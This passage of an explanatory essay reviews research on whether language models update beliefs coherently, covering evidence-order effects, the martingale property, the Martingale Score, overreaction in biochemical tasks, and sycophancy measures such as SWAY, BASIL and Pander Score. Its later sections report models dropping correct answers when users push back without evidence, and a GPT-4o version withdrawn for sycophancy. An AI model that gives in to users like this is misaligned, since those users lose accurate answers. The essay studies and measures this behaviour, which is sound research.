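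A more basic problem with the measured value of α is that the researchers chose b themselves. They gave the correct answer 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 among the others. On a question with four options, this favours the correct answer over each rival by 27 to 1. When they recalculated from the same model answers with 0.51 in place of 0.9, which is about 3 to 1, α rose to about 1.45. With 0.99, or 297 to 1, it fell to 0.70. Even at 0.9, fitting all the data together gave 1.03 instead of 1.16.

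So the experiment can't establish whether the models updated too much. A model might reasonably treat a checker's confirmation of an answer as much stronger evidence than 27 to 1. Testing the model's coherence would require asking for its estimate of the checker's reliability.

In another experiment, GPT-4 received simulated feedback on the same questions for seven rounds, and α fell from 0.84 to 0.54. Farmer and colleagues take this as a sign that revision stabilises itself. But GPT-4 may have given less weight to feedback that repeated what it had already received. The formula assumes that each round deserves full weight, so a sensible discount for repetition would show up as a low exponent.

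### The order of the evidence

With an exponent below 1, the order of the evidence affects the result, because each update discounts the earlier evidence again. Suppose a credence starts at 0.50, and one piece of evidence favours the claim by 9 to 1 while another counts against it by 9 to 1. Bayes' rule leaves the credence at 0.50. With the exponent α at 0.75, the credence ends at 0.60 if the favourable evidence comes last and at 0.40 if it comes first.

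Changing the order of the evidence is a useful test because the evaluator doesn't need to know any likelihoods. If a model starts from the same prior and reaches different posteriors after seeing the same evidence in two orders, at least one of those posteriors disagrees with Bayes' rule. A model that ignored all evidence would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a model follows Bayes' rule.

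It also applies only when the order carries no information. A log that reads "left the depot, returned to the depot" describes a different situation from one with the entries reversed. Coin tosses are the standard example of data whose order is irrelevant, which statisticians call exchangeable. If the coin's bias is fixed but unknown, seven heads and three tails support the same conclusion in any sequence.

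Cheng and colleagues tested order effects with transcripts of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London from 1674 to 1913. They divided each trial into pieces of evidence and showed them to a model over three rounds, starting with the evidence that either most or least favoured conviction. In both orders, the model had seen all the evidence by the third round. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and report "partial invariance" to the order. In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' posteriors also correlated moderately with calculated Bayesian posteriors, while the smaller models did worse.

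Part of the explanation is that language models process text in a way that depends on word order. Nearly all of them are transformers, whose central operation, attention, combines information from different tokens. Attention alone has no built-in way to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", so developers add positional encoding, which marks each token's position. This lets a transformer use word order, but it also makes the same ten coin tosses in a different order a different input. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) similarly argues that the architecture doesn't guarantee the martingale property, a related requirement on average predictions, so a trained model can satisfy it only approximately.

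In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trace the order effects to the positional encoding. They changed the positions of examples in trained models and also trained new models with different encodings. Other causes are possible in principle, since most language models also treat the first example differently from the last by letting each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

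Chlon and colleagues accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that researchers should ask how much worse these effects make the predictions. They measured the difference in bits, the unit of information needed to record an outcome. A fair coin toss takes one bit. After 256 examples of a random outcome with two possible values, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 needed 0.020 bits more per prediction than an exact Bayesian, and the 14-billion-parameter version needed 0.011 more. To prevent extreme penalties, they calculated these scores after mixing each model's probabilities with a 1% share of uniform guessing.

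They also prove that the average loss from using a single order equals the loss from averaging the model's predictions over all orders, plus a non-negative amount. Someone who can run a model several times with the evidence shuffled should therefore average the results. But most users see only one order, and even if the average loss is low, the order can change the decision in a close case. If the model's credence that a defendant is guilty is 0.45 in one order and 0.55 in the other, the verdict may depend on which evidence came last.

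### Why one update proves little

An order test compares two updates. With a single update and no independent knowledge of the likelihoods, nobody can show that a model broke Bayes' rule. For any prior p and posterior q strictly between 0 and 1, there is a likelihood ratio that makes the move correct:

$$\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

The earlier example, a move from 0.20 to 0.75, requires a likelihood ratio of 12. Evidence that occurs 60% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false would produce exactly this update. Some possible evidence could justify any update except one that starts from 0 or 1, because no finite likelihood ratio can change complete certainty.

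To find fault with an update, an evaluator has to fix the likelihoods in some other way. One option is to use evidence whose likelihoods are known, such as flips of a coin with a known bias. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models' updates on coin flips broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that most deviations came from poor priors. Likelihoods are seldom this clear for real questions, though an evaluator can sometimes estimate them from records, such as how often suppliers' emails preceded late deliveries.

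The remaining option is to ask the model itself for the likelihoods, preferably in a new session so that it can't tailor its answer to the update. Suppose a model goes from 0.20 to 0.75 because a user insists that the shipment will be late. In a new session, it estimates that users insist on this in 60% of cases where the shipment is late and 50% of cases where it is on time. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which justifies a posterior of only 0.23. The update is therefore inconsistent with the model's own estimates, although one could argue that the wording of the new question changed its opinion.

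The model would have passed if it had put the second figure at 5%. The main weakness of coherence as a criterion is that a model can assign absurd likelihoods and still apply Bayes' rule to them perfectly.

Language models do sometimes give extreme likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychological experiments by Cao and colleagues, using GPT-4o and Claude as subjects. In one experiment, the models' posteriors came close to what their own priors and likelihoods implied. In another, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means that the evidence could not have occurred if the claim were false. It requires a posterior of 1 from any prior above 0, so one such piece of evidence settles the question. About a quarter of GPT-4o's posteriors in that experiment were nevertheless below 0.95. Those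 posteriors were presumably incoherent, but probably more reasonable than a posterior of 1.

Agreement with Bayes' rule is usually considered necessary for a legitimate update but not sufficient. Similarly, a contradiction in a witness's testimony shows that some of it is false, but the witness may have invented a story that is consistent. If a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior violate Bayes' rule, at least one of them needs to change, and it is useful to know this even when nobody knows which.

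Apple's results suggest that an incoherent update doesn't always leave a model worse off, and such an update may also correct an earlier mistake. The claim that coherence is necessary is therefore more plausible as a condition on the whole set of numbers a model still gives after updating. A model that moves to 0.40 while still rating the email as 18 to 1 evidence for a delay has reached a better credence, but its own rating of the email doesn't justify the move.

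## Unpredictable updates and the martingale test

Checking an update against Bayes' rule requires likelihoods, and for most real questions nobody has good ones. But evaluators can test one consequence of Bayes' rule using only a model's priors and posteriors on many questions. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their credence should raise it today, so a Bayesian's expected posterior equals their prior. This is called the martingale property, because in probability theory a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

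### From Bayes' rule to the martingale property

Suppose a reasoner is about to learn exactly one of several possible pieces of evidence. Each piece e has probability P(e) and would lead to the posterior P(H | e), so the expected posterior is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H\mid e) = \sum_e P(H \text{ and } e) = P(H)$$

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up the probabilities of all the ways H can be true. In the shipment example, the supplier's email arrives with probability 0.28 and raises the credence in a late delivery from 0.20 to 3/7. If no email comes, the credence falls to 0.08/0.72, or 1/9. The expected posterior is 0.28 × 3/7 + 0.72 × 1/9 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, which equals the prior.

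Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* pictures this as a scale. There is a weight at each credence you might have in the future, with heavier weights at the credences you think you're more likely to have. Your present credence has to be the point where the scale balances.

A Bayesian can sometimes predict the likely direction of their next update, so the property is slightly overstated when people summarise it, as they often do, by saying that this is impossible. In the example, the credence has a 72% chance of falling, but it would fall by only 0.09 and would otherwise rise by 0.23, so the expected change is still zero. The size of an update can be predictable too. Someone about to open an envelope containing their exam result knows that their credence in having passed will change a lot.

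All the probabilities in the derivation are the reasoner's own credences. If the supplier actually emails half of its customers, the average posterior will be 0.5 × 3/7 + 0.5 × 1/9, or 0.27. The credence rises on average, even though every update follows Bayes' rule.

### What the property leaves open

He et al. test language models using the martingale property, which they call "the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality". They cite Molavi's *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2021), but its main theorem counts against that claim.

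Molavi imagines an analyst who observes a large group of people with the same prior. Each person privately learns something, and the analyst then sees all the posteriors, but not what anyone expected to learn. Molavi asks when these posteriors could have come from Bayes' rule. For a question with finitely many possible answers, they could have unless the average posterior gives some probability to an answer that the prior ruled out. So if the prior ruled nothing out, any set of posteriors is compatible with Bayesian updating.

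Suppose the supplier automates its emails and now sends one about every shipment. Every customer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.43. The average posterior is far above the prior, even though each customer correctly applied Bayes' rule to an email they had given only a 28% chance of arriving.

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, had reached a similar conclusion about laboratory experiments. If researchers place no restrictions on what their subjects believe about the experiment, "anything goes", including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. Stronger tests need stronger assumptions about what people expected. For a yes-or-no claim, the results that Molavi compares come to this:

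| Assumption about people's expectations | What the posteriors must satisfy |
|---|---|
| They didn't rule out any signal that occurs | The average posterior gives no probability to an answer the prior excluded |
| They thought possible exactly the signals that occur | The prior lies between the lowest and highest posterior, or nobody moves |
| They know how often each signal occurs | The average posterior equals the prior |

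The customers pass only the weakest of these tests. The martingale property, as a claim about observed averages, needs the strongest assumption.

*Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) describes the same gap for a Bayesian with a mistaken model of the world. She expects her own beliefs to satisfy the martingale property because she doesn't question the model, but someone who knew the truth could often predict which way her beliefs would move.

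The mistake can be reasonable. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a formula for the drift when someone only partly trusts an honest source. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier's emails are meaningless and are sent at random for 10% of shipments. In fact, they are as informative as before. By Bayes' rule, an email should now raise the customer's credence to 0.37, and the lack of one should lower it to 0.16. But emails arrive more often than the customer expected, so the average posterior is about 0.22, a small but predictable rise from the prior of 0.20.

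In a later version of *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) doubts that Bayesian updating can be tested at all in many settings. For language models, this is less of a practical problem than it sounds. If a model's credences drift in a way that others can predict, its users would like to know, whether the cause is bad updating or bad expectations. But the drift alone doesn't show which of these two faults the model has.

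### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turned the property into a measurement. For each question they record a prior and an update, and then fit a straight line that predicts the update from the prior:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope β₁. If the martingale property holds for the averages, the expected slope is zero. Four invented claims illustrate the calculation.

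| Claim | Prior | Posterior | Update | Prior minus its mean (0.50) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.005 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.005 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.30 | 0.030 |

The products in the last column sum to 0.035. The squared deviations of the priors sum to 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20. Dividing 0.035 by 0.20 gives a score of 0.175, so a prior that is higher by 0.10 goes with an update that is higher by about 0.018.

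He and colleagues interpret a positive score as belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update further toward the view one already favoured. A single update can't show entrenchment, because the evidence may justify moving from 0.80 to 0.90. But they argue that, over many questions, good evidence should sometimes support the prior view and sometimes count against it.

The slope is an imperfect measure of entrenchment. Suppose a model goes from 0.60 to 0.40 on one claim and from 0.80 to 0.70 on another. It moves against its initial view both times, but its score is 0.5. A score of zero also doesn't establish the martingale property. A model that raised every credence by 0.10 would score zero, since the constant β₀ would absorb the shift. A model that never changed its mind would also score zero, though most people would call it entrenched.

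### Results for six models

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The paper-review questions asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a submission.

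The models either reasoned step by step or debated, with two copies of the same model taking opposite sides. They had no system prompt, one telling them to consider that they might be wrong, or one telling them to argue only for their existing belief and never hint at the opposite view. GPT-4o then assigned a credence to each step.

Step-by-step reasoning has 54 scores, one for each combination of six models, three domains and three prompts, and 51 of them were positive. The debate figures below are averages of the published scores.

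| Domain | Step by step: mean score | Positive | Debate: mean score | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 | 6 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 18 of 18 |

The reported mean of 0.086 for paper review appears to be an average of absolute values. With signs included, the published scores average 0.057. The three negative scores all come from the prompt that instructed models to argue for their existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. Perhaps this instruction made the opening statements so extreme that later steps could only moderate them.

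The other prompts made little difference. The average was 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.072 with the one encouraging critical thinking. In a regression that separated the effects of model, domain, prompt and method, DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, had the lowest tendency to entrenchment. Debate was also associated with less entrenchment in that regression. This fits the forecasting results, where none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero. In paper review, however, debate scored higher than step-by-step reasoning.

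He et al. also tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it was too sycophantic. With no system prompt, it scored 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView, and the version available a week later scored 0.067. The prompts were not identical, but the scores did not clearly distinguish the sycophantic version from its replacement. This isn't very surprising, since no user was pressing the model for agreement in these tasks.

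### Entrenchment and accuracy

In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponds to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, which is what a forecaster would get by always answering 0.5. At a Martingale Score of 0.04, the Brier score on the line is worse than 0.25.

He and colleagues write in a figure caption that the correlation is positive "across all setups". But in their limitations section, they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate it for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth. r/ChangeMyView, where the step-by-step scores were highest, has no ground truth, so the accuracy evidence comes only from forecasting.

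They also describe the link in forecasting as causal, but a correlation between setups can't establish that, even with statistical controls for model, prompt and method. For example, a prompt that forbids any mention of opposing arguments could raise the Martingale Score and reduce accuracy through separate mechanisms.

Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. If a forecaster has no real information about questions that resolve "yes" half the time, a credence of b has an expected Brier score of

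$$0.25 + (b - 0.5)^2$$

A positive slope spreads credences out, which worsens this forecaster's Brier score. The models in this experiment were close to that situation. The harm is real, because their confidence was growing without support, but a positive slope would not necessarily worsen the scores of better forecasters.

### From a positive score to a fault

Suppose a forecaster is well informed but underconfident. Claims to which it first gives a probability of 0.70 are true 80% of the time, and claims to which it gives 0.30 are true 20% of the time. After it reasons carefully, its posteriors for the two groups average 0.80 and 0.20. The average updates are +0.10 and −0.10 across a difference of 0.40 in the priors, so the Martingale Score is 0.5, several times higher than any average in the table.

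Yet the reasoning improved the forecasts. If every claim in the first group went to 0.80, the expected Brier score fell from 0.17 to 0.16, and the same holds for the second group. The forecaster's mistake was in its prior, which gave 0.70 to claims that should have had 0.80. Calling the update entrenchment would wrongly attribute that mistake to the posterior.

This could easily happen when researchers read the prior from the opening of a model's answer. Models often begin by restating the question and noting that it is complicated, and only later commit to a view. An observer would then see moderate early credences move towards 0 or 1, even if the model's opinion hadn't changed. Calibration data for the opening credences would help by showing whether claims given 0.70 come true 70% of the time, but nobody can collect such data in domains like r/ChangeMyView.

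#### Errors in measuring the prior

Random measurement error biases the score in the other direction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, point out that an error in the prior enters the regression twice. If the measured prior is too high by 0.05, the measured update is too low by 0.05, so high priors appear to go with low updates. For a perfectly rational agent, the slope approaches

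$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(b) + \sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the error and Var(b) is the variance of the true priors. If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the error has one of 0.05, a perfect Bayesian scores −0.06.

Akke and colleagues correct for this with the belief from one step earlier, which has its own separate error:

$$\tilde M = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\ b_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(b_t,\ b_{t-1})}$$

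They tested both versions on a simulated agent that updated exactly by Bayes' rule, with artificial noise added to its reported beliefs. The uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This kind of noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and it may mean the true scores are higher. It might explain some of the slightly negative scores for debate. But the correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent, and one judge scoring a whole chain of reasoning may make the same error throughout.

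#### What the judge was asked

He et al. prompted the judge to report its own belief after reading each step, as "an independent third-party observer", rather than to estimate what the reasoning model believed. If one-sided arguments persuade GPT-4o too easily, its credence will rise as it reads them, regardless of what the reasoning model believed. Agreement between judges doesn't remove this problem if they all answered the same question.

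The judge also received the complete chain of reasoning at once. Its instructions were to base each credence on the current and earlier steps, but the later steps were already in its context. If they influenced the early scores, they could create a positive slope from nothing. Suppose a fraction λ of each coming update leaks into the measured prior. For a reasoner with no predictable updates, the slope would be

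$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)\operatorname{Var}(\Delta b)}{\operatorname{Var}(b) + \lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(\Delta b)}$$

If priors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and updates have one of 0.10, a leak of one quarter gives a score of 0.046. That is higher than the average forecasting score but less than half the average for r/ChangeMyView. Scoring each step in a separate session, with the later text removed, would show whether such a leak occurs.

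#### Scores per step

The published scores are for single steps. On r/ChangeMyView, GPT-4o with no system prompt scored 0.067. If the expected update stays linear in the current belief, a belief's distance from the point where the expected update is zero grows by 6.7% per step on average. Over ten steps it grows by a factor of 1.067¹⁰, or about 1.91, so the score for the whole chain would be about 0.91. If the expected update is zero at 0.5, a belief that starts at 0.60 would end at about 0.69 on average.

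Small scores per step can therefore correspond to a large total effect. The extrapolation can't be right for every belief, because one that starts at 0.80 would end at 1.07. Updates must get smaller at some point as a belief approaches certainty.

Scores per step also depend on how a model divides its reasoning, which the prompt asked it to do with empty lines. If a model split the same argument into twenty steps instead of ten, its total change would be the same, but its score per step would fall to 0.033. This makes comparisons between models uncertain. Comparisons between step-by-step reasoning and debate are even less certain, because a turn in a debate is a different unit from a paragraph of reasoning.

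### Letting a model generate its own evidence

When a model's credences drift on real questions, the reason may be that its expectations about the evidence were wrong. Researchers can rule this out by having the model generate the evidence itself. Its expectations about its own output can't be wrong in the same way, and the output contains no new information about the world.

Falck, Wang and Holmes, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate the idea with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to predict the rest. The model could predict patient 100 immediately, or it could first generate results for patients 51 to 99, add them to its context and then predict patient 100. Over many repetitions, both methods should give the same average prediction, and it should match the prediction for patient 51, because the order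 of the patients carries no information. If the average changes, the model has gained apparent knowledge from its own output. The researchers call this an "introspective hallucination".

They tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After seeing 50 outcomes of a biased coin, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian while generating 25 more, but GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations became more common when the models generated 100 instead of 25. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated.

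Occasional lapses may explain some of the trouble with long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each outcome, it has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 outcomes. The researchers therefore concentrated on shorter sequences.

These models are old and the tasks are artificial. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly in one context, one letter per line, and recorded the exact probability of each option before every answer. Only the model's own previous answers were added to the context, so its probabilities should have stayed the same on average.

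The model's probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of earlier answers eventually gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. They removed most of the early drift by supplying five "seed" answers that they had sampled independently beforehand. Fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones also removed most of it.

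The settled belief was not always the better one. On a test of everyday knowledge, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but the answer it gave most often in the repeated sequences was right only 50% of the time. Seed answers brought this back to 78%. The prompt's sample sequence of mixed letters might have encouraged variety, although Kim and colleagues report that the models took only the format from it. Fine-tuning combined with five seeds reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on this test from 0.107 to 0.067. But on a set of science questions, the gap was larger for the fine-tuned model with one seed (0.194) than for the original model asked directly (0.125). Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property doesn't guarantee calibration or truth.

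Tests that use self-generated evidence measure whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another, while averages over real questions also depend on how well the model predicts the world. A model could therefore pass the first kind of test and still be predictably wrong in its forecasts.

### Movement and uncertainty

The slope can miss a model whose credence moves back and forth too much with little net change. Augenblick and Rabin propose a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, based on the idea that a Bayesian whose beliefs move should on average become more certain. For a yes-or-no claim with credence b, one can measure uncertainty as b(1 − b), which is highest when b is 0.5 and zero when b is 0 or 1. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence.

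The martingale property makes expected movement equal to the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a prior p and a posterior q whose expected value is p,

$$E[(q-p)^2] = E[q^2] - p^2 = p(1-p) - E[q(1-q)]$$

In the shipment example, the email moves the credence by 0.229 with probability 0.28, and its absence moves it by 0.089 with probability 0.72. The expected squared movement is about 0.020. Uncertainty starts at 0.16 and rises to 0.245 if the email arrives or falls to 0.099 if it doesn't, which averages to about 0.140. The expected reduction in uncertainty is therefore also about 0.020, even though the email would leave the customer less certain.

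Suppose a model's probability starts at 0.40 and switches between 0.40 and 0.60 ten times, ending where it began. Each switch adds 0.04 to the total movement, which reaches 0.40, while uncertainty remains at its initial 0.24. A Bayesian's expected movement can't exceed that initial uncertainty. One such sequence could happen by chance, but many would indicate overreaction.

A model whose belief rises from 0.50 to 1.00 in ten equal steps shows the opposite pattern. The belief's total movement is only 0.025, but its uncertainty falls by 0.25. Real evidence rarely moves a belief in the same direction by the same small amount ten times in a row, so many such climbs suggest that the model was heading for its conclusion from the beginning.

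The comparison can't detect every failure. A model that never updates passes, because its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero. A model that goes from 0.50 to 0 or 1 on a coin toss and stays there also passes, because both quantities are 0.25. Both tests follow from the martingale property, and neither measures whether the model's new confidence is related to the truth.

### Newer models overreact to data

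Akke and colleagues applied both diagnostics, corrected for noise, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models had to find the best candidate in a large set of proteins, molecules or reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds they chose a few experiments, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data. GPT-5-mini read the tested model's reasoning and estimated the probability that model assigned to each ingredient belonging to the best candidate.

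The slopes were negative and movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty at every round and under every type of prompt. The models therefore overreacted, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Because emphatic language might mislead a judge, Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from which experiments the models chose. The two measures correlated at 0.76, and both showed overreaction.

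Newer models may still entrench. In He and colleagues' experiments, only the model's own reasoning, or its copy's in debate, came between the prior and the posterior, while in the biochemical task new results arrived every round. A model could entrench when it reasons without new data and still update too much when it receives some. Settling this would require testing the same models in both situations.

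A negative slope can also come from initial overconfidence, the reverse of the timid forecaster's problem. If claims that a model puts at 0.90 are true 70% of the time, and those at 0.10 are true 30% of the time, accurate updating will move its credences towards the middle on average and give a slope of −0.5. So the models may have started out overconfident about chemistry and then updated correctly on the results.

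One of the prompts makes this less plausible as a complete explanation. It removed the chemistry and described the options with unrelated labels, such as makes of car and kinds of tree, so the models had almost no relevant knowledge to be overconfident about. They still overreacted about as much. They could have become overconfident after the first round of results, but that would itself have been an overreaction.

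He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective, and the fine-tuning by Kim and colleagues is a step toward this. The easiest way for a model to score zero is to stop updating, so training would also have to reward accuracy, for instance through the Brier score on forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

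## Support for a claim versus pressure to agree

Suppose a model raises its credence in a claim by 0.10 whenever the user seems to believe it and lowers it by 0.10 whenever the user seems to doubt it. If users believe and doubt equally often regardless of the model's prior, the model's Martingale Score will be zero. The prior doesn't predict the direction of the updates, but the updates follow the users' opinions and may have nothing to do with the evidence.

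Under another criterion, an update is legitimate if its size is proportional to the support the model has for the claim at the time. A textbook usually gives a claim strong support, a stranger's guess gives it a little, and a user's wish that it were true gives it almost none. Sycophancy and ignoring a good correction both violate this criterion.

### Support at the time or correctness afterwards

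Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reject judging an update by whether the model ends up with the right answer. That test is easier to apply, but it relies on information the model could not have used when it updated. Credible evidence can point to a false answer, and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true.

The supplier's email was good evidence of a delay even if the shipment then arrived on time. A model can also reach a correct answer for a poor reason. Suppose it believes that a museum closes at 5 pm, and a user says "I have a feeling it's 6". If 6 is right, switching makes the model's answer correct, but a model that changes its answer because of a user's feeling will do so just as readily when the feeling is wrong.

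Correctness is practical to measure because researchers can check answers against an answer key. It is also informative over many cases, since a good way of updating should usually improve accuracy. But accuracy also depends on how often the users in the test are right. A model that agrees with everyone will be as accurate as its users, whether they are right 90% of the time or 10%.

### Whether bare disagreement is evidence

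A user who replies "I don't think that's right" gives no argument, but the reply may still be evidence. Suppose a model is 0.90 sure of its answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Of 100 such answers, 90 are right and draw 27 objections, while 10 are wrong and draw 6. So 27 of the 33 answers that draw an objection are right, and the model should lower its confidence to about 0.82. It should keep its answer but sound a little less sure.

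If the user could have objected and didn't, the model's confidence should rise to 63/67, or about 0.94.

The justified change depends on how well the objector can tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Who objects | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | 60% | 30% | 0.82 |
| Someone who objects at random | 30% | 30% | 0.90 |
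| An expert | 90% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Someone who claims to be an expert, when half of such claims are true | 75% | 17.5% | 0.68 |

The expert also gives no reason, but the model should now think its answer is probably wrong. The last row averages the rates for the expert and the ordinary user, and with those averaged rates the model should keep its answer.

In many sycophancy experiments, a script challenges every answer, right or wrong, so the challenge has a likelihood ratio of 1. The model usually can't detect this, so it can reasonably respond as it would to an ordinary user. These experiments therefore reveal a fault only when the model updates more than an ordinary user's objection would justify.

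Like the forwarded email, a repeated objection adds no evidence if everyone who objects once would object again, so the model's confidence should stay at 0.82. If the model counted each repetition as new evidence, its confidence would fall to 0.69, then 0.53, then 0.36, and it would give up a probably correct answer at the fourth objection. Independent objections from four users would justify the same fall. A repeated objection can carry some information if the model explained its answer in between, because mistaken users are more likely to have backed down.

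An objection on its own also doesn't favour any particular alternative. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to one of four options and divides the rest equally. After an ordinary user objects, the probability of its answer falls to 0.43, but each of the other three has only 0.19, so the original answer is still the best one available.

Claims from sources with an interest in the answer deserve less weight. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a sender chooses what to reveal and a receiver who knows the sender's policy applies Bayes' rule. Suppose a supplier writes "everything is on schedule" about all its punctual shipments and half of its late ones. If 20% of shipments are late, this message should lower a customer's credence in a delay only to 1/9, and its absence should raise that credence to 1.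 A customer who knows the policy isn't misled on average, but one who takes the message at face value will underestimate the chance of a delay.

### Separating deference from evidence

Researchers disagree about whether a user's opinion counts as evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, hold the facts in a prompt fixed and vary only the stance the user expresses, for instance "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". They then compute

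$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user leans yes})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user leans no})}$$

with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. A model that says "yes" 60% of the time in the first situation and 30% in the second scores about 0.30. Across six models and three sets of questions, the scores were mostly positive, and they generally rose as the user sounded more certain. Bhalla and Gligorić say that the added phrases contain no evidence, so any shift is a response to social pressure.

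*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. This seems right for ordinary matters of fact, since people who say they are certain are probably correct more often than people who say "maybe". Zero is the ideal score only if the user's opinion is no evidence about the answer, which is plausible for some of the debate questions in SWAY. It is less plausible for the task of choosing the better of two responses, since users know something about which is better for them.

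Atwell and colleagues give the model the same opinion twice, once from an unnamed third party and once from the user, and attribute the extra shift in the user's case to sycophancy. This control avoids having to decide how much the opinion is worth as evidence, provided that the user and the third party are equally reliable. They may not be if, for example, the question is about the user's own negotiation.

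Atwell and colleagues also compared each posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Whether sycophancy increased the error depended on whether the model otherwise updated too much or too little. In a model that updates too little, deference can accidentally bring the posterior closer to the Bayesian value, which they call being right for the wrong reason.

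Researchers can also choose claims about which users are unlikely to know anything new. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, did this with 349 claims, including the claim that daily social media use raises adolescent anxiety and depression by more than a stated amount. They wrote 32 prompts per claim with varying attitudes and removed any that contained new evidence. Other language models then estimated the credence expressed in each prompt and each response. The Pander Score is the slope from regressing the response's log odds on the user's, multiplied by 100.

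The leading models from eight developers scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2) in conversation. Scores rose to between 17 and 70 when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered.

With a score of 28, a model that is 0.90 sure when talking to an undecided user would drop to about 0.83 with a user who seems to give the claim a 10% chance. That is almost the same as the drop that an ordinary objection justified above. Whether the shift is sycophantic therefore depends on the choice of claims, not on its size. Published research on social media looks like a sound choice, since a user's hunch should add very little to what the model has read.

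### Yielding and updating in four open models

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of answer change. In "unsupported-yielding", a model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back without new information. In "rational-updating", it replaces a wrong answer with the correct one after receiving evidence.

One study tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact verification and mathematical word problems. After the model answered, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a reference note supporting the correct answer. In a third condition, the note had the same content but began with "I think".

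| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on the note | Updates on the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

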